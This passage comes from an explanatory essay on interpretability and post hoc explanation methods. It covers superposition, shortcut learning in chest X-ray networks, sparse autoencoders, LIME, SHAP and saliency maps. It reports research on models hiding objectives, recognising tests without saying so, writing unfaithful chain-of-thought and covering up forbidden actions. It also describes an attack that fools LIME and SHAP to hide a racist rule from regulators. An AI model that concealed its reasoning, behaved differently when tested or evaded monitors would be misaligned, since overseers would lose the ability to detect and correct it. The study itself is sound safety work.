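Suppose an inspector wants a list of what this network responds to. The first unit rises with a patch and falls with a marker or a drain. The second doesn't respond to patches, but rises with a marker and falls with a drain. Going unit by unit gives two entries, neither of which matches a single feature. The inspector might well label the first unit a patch detector and miss the marker. Someone who knew the three directions could do much better, but the network doesn't come with a list of its directions, or even a count of them.

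Superposition is easier in real layers, which have thousands of units, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units. In a layer of 1,000 units, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.03. But these small overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference is typically about 0.3 times the strength of the feature someone is trying to read. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same pattern in a small model, where the unwanted overlaps are minimal at low compression and substantial at high compression.

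Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features, some more important than others, into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The experiments prove that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what they imply about real networks.

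### How tangled are real networks?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped to find. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the famous unit that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

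Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimated that about 90% of the unit responses had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had estimated that about 1.7% of a language model's units were interpretable, by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the apparent muddle to units whose responses spread from one idea to related ones during training. One unit first detected the sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

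According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's, which counts units whose triggers a person can describe. Understanding a model's workings also requires knowing how the units combine to produce its behaviour.

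If Cammarata is right, premise 4 is weaker than it looked, because inspectors could study a network's own units without first untangling them. His percentages depend on how he decides whether a unit has one job or two, as he acknowledges, and he puts the share of responses not yet understood at 2% to 4%. In a network with a million units, 3% would be 30,000. Even with a correct label, an inspector might know that a unit responds to the metal marker but not whether it affects the diagnosis, which is the question that matters for safety.

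Learned representations are hard to read partly because networks are so large. A layer with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs of units that might work together, and a network has many layers. Software can propose labels and test connections much faster than people can, but someone then has to check how often the software is wrong.

### Same scores, different insides

Two networks can behave identically and share almost no internal numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to produce such a pair. In a layer where the design doesn't single out individual units, an engineer can multiply the activations by a random invertible matrix and adjust the next layer to undo the change. The outputs stay the same, so no test of behaviour could tell the two versions apart, but every number in that layer now means something different.

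Networks that merely agree on the test cases are more worrying, because they may disagree on later ones. Training typically starts from random weights and involves other random choices, so each run gives a different network. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* quotes a researcher who describes "a whole range of models" that could result. An inspector who has worked out what one of them does can't assume the others do the same. The same problem arises whenever a developer retrains a product.

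A network can also learn cues that work only under its training conditions. The National Academies committee gives the example of a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew it. The drone's failure was visible, but a medical network that uses the wrong cue can go on producing plausible scores.

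### What X-ray networks learned

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, about 1% of which showed pneumonia.

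The higher figure overstated how well the network detected pneumonia. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

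Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit such differences by training them on groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the score at those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. A buyer who saw only the developer's test results would therefore have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

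The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. But covering the marker wouldn't have solved the problem, because most of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source. This shows that the images contain information about where they were taken, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The experiment with 20,000 patients is better evidence that it did. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

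Even training and testing a network within one hospital may not prevent the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one type of image with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only after looking through the images by hand.

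Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks on data that made such shortcuts almost unavoidable, because all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from its own sources and 0.76 on images from elsewhere. They expected better results with a second dataset, which came from a single region, but the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on outside images. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals were using such models widely.

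DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts. Maps of the pixels that most affected the score, a kind of feature attribution, often highlighted the left and right markers. Such maps can mislead, so the team tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In the positive image, this cut the predicted odds of Covid-19 by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The team also found signs that networks can learn genuine changes in the lungs as well as the markers.

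Logistic regression, a simpler type of model used for Epic's first sepsis score, lost as much performance at new hospitals as the neural networks did. The fault was in the data, and a model built to be readable can learn it too, though an inspector may be more likely to notice it.

Testing at more hospitals won't expose every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It might do well at any hospital that follows the same practice, yet miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) still lists chest drains among the field's known shortcuts, along with the fonts of text labels and whether the patient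 was lying down. The best medical argument for looking inside a network is that it can perform well at many hospitals while relying on a dangerous shortcut.

### Unpacking a layer

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. They run the original network on a very large number of inputs and record one layer's activations x. The autoencoder converts each x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Calling the rebuilt version x̂, its training minimises

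L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many entries at once, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. For the imaginary X-ray layer, an ideal autoencoder would take in two numbers and return three, one each for the patch, the marker and the drain. The researcher then names each entry after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

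The penalty can also produce entries that don't correspond to the network's features. Suppose patches and markers often appear together. Representing them separately adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the second term. But v₁ + v₂ is a direction of length 1, so a single entry for "patch with marker" adds only 1 and rebuilds the activations just as well. An autoencoder with spare entries will tend to create this combined entry. An inspector might then conclude that the network has a special response to the combination, when it only has separate responses to patches and markers.

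Training an autoencoder twice on the same network may not give the same list of features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a language model from Meta, only about 30% of the features matched across runs.

Autoencoders have nonetheless helped people find hidden properties of models. In an experiment published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment is better evidence that greater access helps than that autoencoders do.

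The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detectors had not been trained on. Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a network's activations, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites a similar lesson from Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, where pushing the activations in a chosen direction worked better than complex methods.

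Some newer tools translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic's auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without stating this in its output. This affects how far test results can be trusted, because a system that recognises a test might behave differently outside it.

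The training rewards accurate rebuilding whether or not the descriptions are true or readable, so the two models could in principle settle on phrases that work as a private code and mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods, and an inspector would have to do the same.

Another method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how activations in a middle layer affect the output and uses this to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some parts of the text corrupts its estimates. Their version discards the noisy parts and filters out spurious words, and it identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably. Filtering makes the results easier to use, but an inspector would want to know how often it removes a real signal.

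### Tracing and changing a computation

Knowing a network's features doesn't show how they lead to an output. Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2025, is meant to show this for one prompt at a time. Researchers first train sparse units to imitate what the layers do to their inputs, and substitute these units for parts of the original network. They run the substitute on the prompt and add correction terms so that its numbers match the original's exactly. For each pair of active units, they calculate how much one contributes to the other. They then discard the small contributions, which leaves a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

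In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model took the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

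The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. The diagram can't explain how the model determines which earlier words affect which later ones, because the method holds fixed the attention mechanism that does this. The correction terms guarantee a match even if the substitute units are poor, so an inspector has to check how much of the answer depends on those corrections, which could hide a shortcut.

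Changing a feature and watching the output, as in the California test, is the strongest check available on any of these tools because it shows whether the feature affects the output, not just whether it is present. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

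Superposition makes such changes imprecise. Suppose the imaginary layer receives an image with only a marker, so x = v₂. To remove any trace of a patch, the inspector subtracts the part of x that lies along v₁. This lowers the reading for the marker from 1 to ¾ because v₁ and v₂ overlap. If the diagnosis changes, the inspector could wrongly attribute the change to the patch feature when the weaker marker reading caused it.

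Several explanations may also fit the same network. In the 2025 paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned simple logical rules. They found many separate circuits that could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had more than one valid interpretation. These networks were small enough to search thoroughly, which nobody can do with a large one.

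A safety inspector may not need a unique explanation of an X-ray network. If, in every good account of the network, changing a marker on the image barely affects the score, the other differences between the accounts matter little. But if one account gives the marker an important role and another leaves it out, an inspector who has found only the second would have no reason to keep looking.

### What an inspector could certify

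Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

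Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgent needs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude models and others have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. An inspector can't count on getting a complete account of a large network soon, though neither reason implies that full understanding is impossible. The tools now getting the most attention are better suited to investigating a particular behaviour than to certifying a system in general.

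Current tools let an inspector test a specific suspicion reasonably well, such as the suspicion that the X-ray network uses the metal marker. The inspector could swap markers in 10,000 varied images and count how often the score changes by more than a set amount. If it never does, the 3/n rule from ordinary testing puts the true rate below about 0.03% for images of that kind. The inspector could also train a probe to identify the hospital from the activations in a middle layer. If the probe succeeds, that layer carries the information, and changing the activations along the relevant direction can help show whether the network uses it. If the probe fails, the layer may still carry the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

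An inspector can't certify that a network has no harmful shortcuts. Suppose an autoencoder produces 100,000 features, and the inspector finds nothing suspicious in a random sample of 300. By the same rule, up to 1% of the features, or 1,000, could still be shortcuts, and a single one could cause wrong diagnoses. Even examining all 100,000 would not rule out shortcuts, because the autoencoder may have merged features or left some out. If the developer retrains the network, the inspector would have to find the relevant directions again before repeating even the test for hospital information.

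## Explanations produced after the fact

Nobody can yet follow a large network's reasoning from input to output, so many developers use a second program to explain each result after the model produces it, which is called a post hoc explanation. A lender's software might list the facts that counted most against an applicant, and a hospital's might shade the part of an X-ray that raised the score most. If these explanations were reliable, premise 4 of the argument for transparency would matter much less, because people could learn why a model reached a decision without anyone deciphering its weights. Their reliability depends on their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. An unfaithful explanation can look as sensible as a faithful one, so people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful from the explanation alone.

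### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is one of the most popular methods, and it needs no access to a model's weights. To explain why a lender's model refused an applicant, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a smaller debt in another, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results. The formula's weights serve as the explanation.

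Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write LIME's objective as finding the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, and the sum runs over the altered copies x′. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the real application, so the formula has to fit those best. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs the formula uses.

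An X-ray has far too many pixels for a short formula, so for images LIME gives a weight to each patch of neighbouring pixels instead, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The textbook warns that the simple formula can be very different from the network it describes, and that two nearly identical images can get notably different explanations.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey of the field, gives an example in which a model predicted with a probability of 1 that a loan customer would default, and LIME's formula gave 0.99. The close match is only mildly reassuring, because many formulas could produce 0.99 for this customer while attributing the risk to different facts. According to the survey, researchers don't agree on how wide the neighbourhood around a case should be, and LIME may be unfit where the law requires a complete explanation.

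### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to machine learning in a method called SHAP. It showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only one way of assigning the scores has a certain set of desirable properties.

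To calculate the values, start with a baseline case, such as an average applicant, and switch the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, in random order. Each switch may change the model's output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. For input i out of n inputs, this is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order.

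Twenty inputs have about a million possible combinations, and 30 have over a billion. Calculating Shapley values exactly is therefore often impractical, as *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) points out, so software usually estimates them from a sample of orders or combinations. Someone also has to choose the baseline, and a different choice can change the scores for the same decision.

### Two banks with the same explanation

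Suppose two banks check loan applicants for two black marks, an unpaid bill and less than a year in their current job. Bank A refuses a loan only if the applicant has both marks, while Bank B refuses if the applicant has at least one. In the table, 1 means refusal and 0 means approval. The applicant in this example has both marks, and the baseline is a person with neither.

| | Bank A: both needed | Bank B: either suffices |
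|---|---|---|
| Neither mark (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| Unpaid bill only | 0 | 1 |
| New job only | 0 | 1 |
| Both marks (the applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each mark | ½ | ½ |
| If the applicant pays the bill | Approved | Still refused |

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. At Bank A, adding the unpaid bill first changes nothing, and adding it second turns an approval into a refusal, so its average effect is (0 + 1)/2 = ½. At Bank B, adding it first causes the refusal, and adding it second changes nothing, so the average is again ½. The new job's average effect is also ½ at both banks, for the same reason.

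Both explanations correctly divide responsibility for the refusal. But most applicants want to know what they could change to get the loan, and the scores don't show this. Paying the bill would be enough at Bank A, but Bank B would refuse the applicant again.

A clinician could be misled in the same way. Suppose an alert depends on a high temperature and a fast heartbeat, each with a score of ½, and a nurse then discovers that the thermometer is broken. The alert is still justified if either sign is enough to trigger it, but not if the software requires both.

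LIME can distinguish the two banks, but only with a suitable neighbourhood, a setting the applicant would never see. Ignoring the penalty for complexity, the best-fitting formula gives each mark a weight of ½ at both banks if all four combinations count equally. If a copy of the application with one mark removed instead counts for a quarter as much as the original, and a copy with both removed counts for a sixteenth, the weights become 0.8 at Bank A and 0.2 at Bank B. The difference correctly suggests that removing one mark matters more at Bank A.

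The simplest solution is to rerun the model with the bill marked as paid. This directly answers the applicant's question, at least for the current version of the model, and is close to what the EU's top court suggested in the Austrian credit case.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is far more general. Their main theorem covers feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which follows a path from the baseline to the real input and adds up how sensitive the model is to each feature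 along the way.

Suppose a model uses only income and predicts a 30% chance of approval for one applicant, compared with an average of 50%. Completeness requires income's score to equal the difference, −20 percentage points. The model's learned curve could be rising or falling at this applicant's income, but the score would be −20 either way, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning slightly more would help.

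In richer models, almost any score is compatible with almost any behaviour near the applicant, because the score also depends on how the model behaves on cases far away. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at two common tasks: telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, and telling whether the model responds to the feature at all. They cite an analysis of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival, which doesn't follow in general.

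The theorem covers the worst case among all the models that a flexible method could produce, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and compared the attributions for 20 test cases with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the researchers scored the images by single pixels, which is a harsher test than checking whether a map highlights roughly the right area.

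The proposed fix is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model many times. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects an X-ray score, and can assume that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single pixel would need five runs. The number of runs rises exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits a specific suspicion better than an open-ended search.

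*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking features that tend to rise and fall together. Suppose applicants with higher incomes nearly always have more savings. A lender that trains its model twice may get two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on savings. A faithful ranking must put income first for one version and savings first for the other, so it can't also stay the same when the lender retrains. To be both faithful and stable, the ranking must leave some pairs of features unordered and report income and savings as a tie. The paper includes a computer-checked proof and a template for disclosing this kind of instability. A ranking can still be faithful to one fixed model, but an applicant who reapplies after an update may get a different main reason even if their finances haven't changed.

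### Maps that survive scrambling

Saliency maps, the most familiar explanations for image classifiers, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that it can be a serious mistake to judge a map, as people often do, by whether it highlights something sensible, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the layers nearest the output back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change completely. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the score, did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network.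 But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were randomized.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, lost any relation to the original signs almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages. The method multiplies the model's sensitivities by the image itself, so the shape of the image can show through even when the sensitivities are random.

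In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. They also found that several saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any model. A radiologist shown such a map might see the outline of a lung and conclude that the network had relied on the lung.

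Later researchers questioned how much the scrambling test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. The study used pictures that each contained a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name and differed from its maps for a random network, so the method passed the test. When a photograph has a single obvious object, a good map and an edge detector may well highlight the same thing.

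Passing the weight-scrambling test doesn't show that a saliency map is right either, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and suggested that random weights may make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change, and so pass, partly because it has become noisier. The test is best at ruling out a method for a particular use.

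### Hiding a biased rule

Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Slack and colleagues imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but must let a regulator examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods feed the model altered copies of real cases. Many of these copies are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of prison records, so software can learn to recognise them.

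The researchers built models with a detector that judged whether each input seemed to describe a real person or to be synthetic. The models applied a rule based only on race or gender to inputs that looked real, and used a harmless feature for those that looked synthetic. On data about 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the hidden rule labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.

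The attack fooled LIME in every test case from the Florida data. LIME ranked the harmless feature first, although race decided every real prediction. In one example, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the harmless feature took on the full 0.42. The attack also worked in every case on data about crime in 1,994 US communities, and in 91% of cases on data about 1,000 German loan applicants.

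SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME. The attack kept race from ranking as the most important feature in 84% of the Florida cases when the model used one harmless feature as a disguise, and in 67% when it used two. Versions built to fool SHAP matched the hidden rule in 91% of the Florida cases and 75% of the community cases, while those built to fool LIME always matched it.

The attack depends on the detector, and when the detector couldn't reliably tell altered copies from real people, both methods identified race as the most important feature. More realistic copies should therefore make the attack harder, and researchers continue to look for defences, such as the one proposed in *SHLIME* (2025). In the Florida case, a regulator could more simply tabulate the model's real decisions by race. The table would show that the model labelled all African American defendants high-risk and nobody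 else, whatever the explanation methods showed. The company could still give the regulator a different model from the one it uses, so the decisions must come from the system in operation.

An honest company has no reason to build such a detector, but its LIME and SHAP explanations have the same underlying weakness. They explain a real decision partly by how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and that behaviour is largely an accident of training.

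### When a model writes out its reasoning

Large language models can describe their own reasoning, and many write a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Unlike a LIME explanation, this text comes before the answer and can help produce it. It is therefore not strictly post hoc, but people use it for the same purpose, and it raises the same question of faithfulness.

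In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

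Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have favoured "yes" for a reason it didn't state. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

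Researchers can also alter the reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after most of the steps are removed, it probably didn't depend on them. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on arithmetic is weak evidence of how far a doctor can rely on the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

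Written reasoning can be useful for safety even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a person or another program can step in. Researchers use the term monitorability for how easily an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and above all whether it will cause harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading models' reasoning as a promising but imperfect safeguard, warns that it might be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability.

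Evidence from late 2026 supports that warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Better initial training and some design changes improve the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, can increase the second, as can training on text from other models. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported similar results from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of new models. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute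 expected.

A hospital or regulator that relies on written reasoning to monitor models would need to know whether this still works for the model in use. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. One condition is that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, which may not happen if the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model. If several indicators give warnings, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed.

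### Which questions explanations can answer

Post hoc explanations are most useful to engineers who are looking for faults and can check what they find. In the study of Covid-19 X-ray networks by DeGrave and colleagues, for example, saliency maps led the researchers to suspect that the networks were relying on the metal markers, and swapping the markers confirmed it. The maps could have been wrong about half the time and still saved the researchers work, because checking a false lead takes an engineer little time.

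A clinician with one patient usually can't carry out that second step. If a map highlights the lung, the clinician may conclude that the network used the right evidence, and couldn't tell from the map if it hadn't. Whether explanations lead people to rely too much on software is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment. A hospital could at least let clinicians rerun a case without a doubtful reading, which would have answered the question about the broken thermometer.

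A model's written reasoning can reveal something that influenced its output, but it can't rule out other influences. If a model that drafts diagnoses writes that it relied on a note from the patient's previous doctor, staff can check the note. They can't conclude that the note had no influence just because the model didn't mention it.

Explanations are least suited to proving that a model doesn't use a particular factor. A regulator who wants to know whether race affects a bail score, or whether the choice of scanner affects an X-ray network's output, can't find out from a list of important features, even from an honest developer. The regulator needs the model's decisions on real cases and the freedom to change inputs and run it again. Those tests treat the model as a black box, so their results hold only for the inputs tried, and they don't close the evidence gap described in premise 4.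 The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead.

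## Models simple enough to read

When Rudin gave this advice, she had not found a high-stakes use that needed a black box. If she is right, premise 4 of the argument for transparency describes a choice by developers, who could often choose differently.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the original unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

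An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to the scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not use race. It uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a formula containing race could reproduce the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

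Her other main premise is that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones, at least on tables of meaningful inputs such as age or blood pressure. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly.

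The premise about explanations is too broad, because it applies only to substitutes for the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly right. A lender can rerun its model with an unpaid bill marked as paid and tell the applicant truthfully whether the bill affected the decision, without reproducing the model. Rudin objects that people also need to combine a prediction with facts the model lacks. For example, a judge who could read the COMPAS formula would see that it ignores how serious the current crime is. Her case therefore depends heavily on accuracy. There is little reason to use an opaque model if a readable one is as accurate, but if the readable one is less accurate, someone has to weigh the extra errors against the benefits of being able to read it.

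### Rule lists, scores and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
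3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older methods add rules one at a time without searching for the best combination, and can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS found the best possible rule list for this formula in under a minute.

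A sparse score adds up a few whole-number points. In one that Rudin describes, a person leaving prison gets a point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24. Being 40 or older subtracts a point. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a 73% risk of arrest within three years. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a 27% risk. Doctors have long written such scores by hand, but here an algorithm chose the questions and the points.

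An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

If y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g usually converts p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). β₀ is a baseline, xⱼ is the patient's value for input j, and fⱼ is the curve that converts that value into an increase or decrease in risk.

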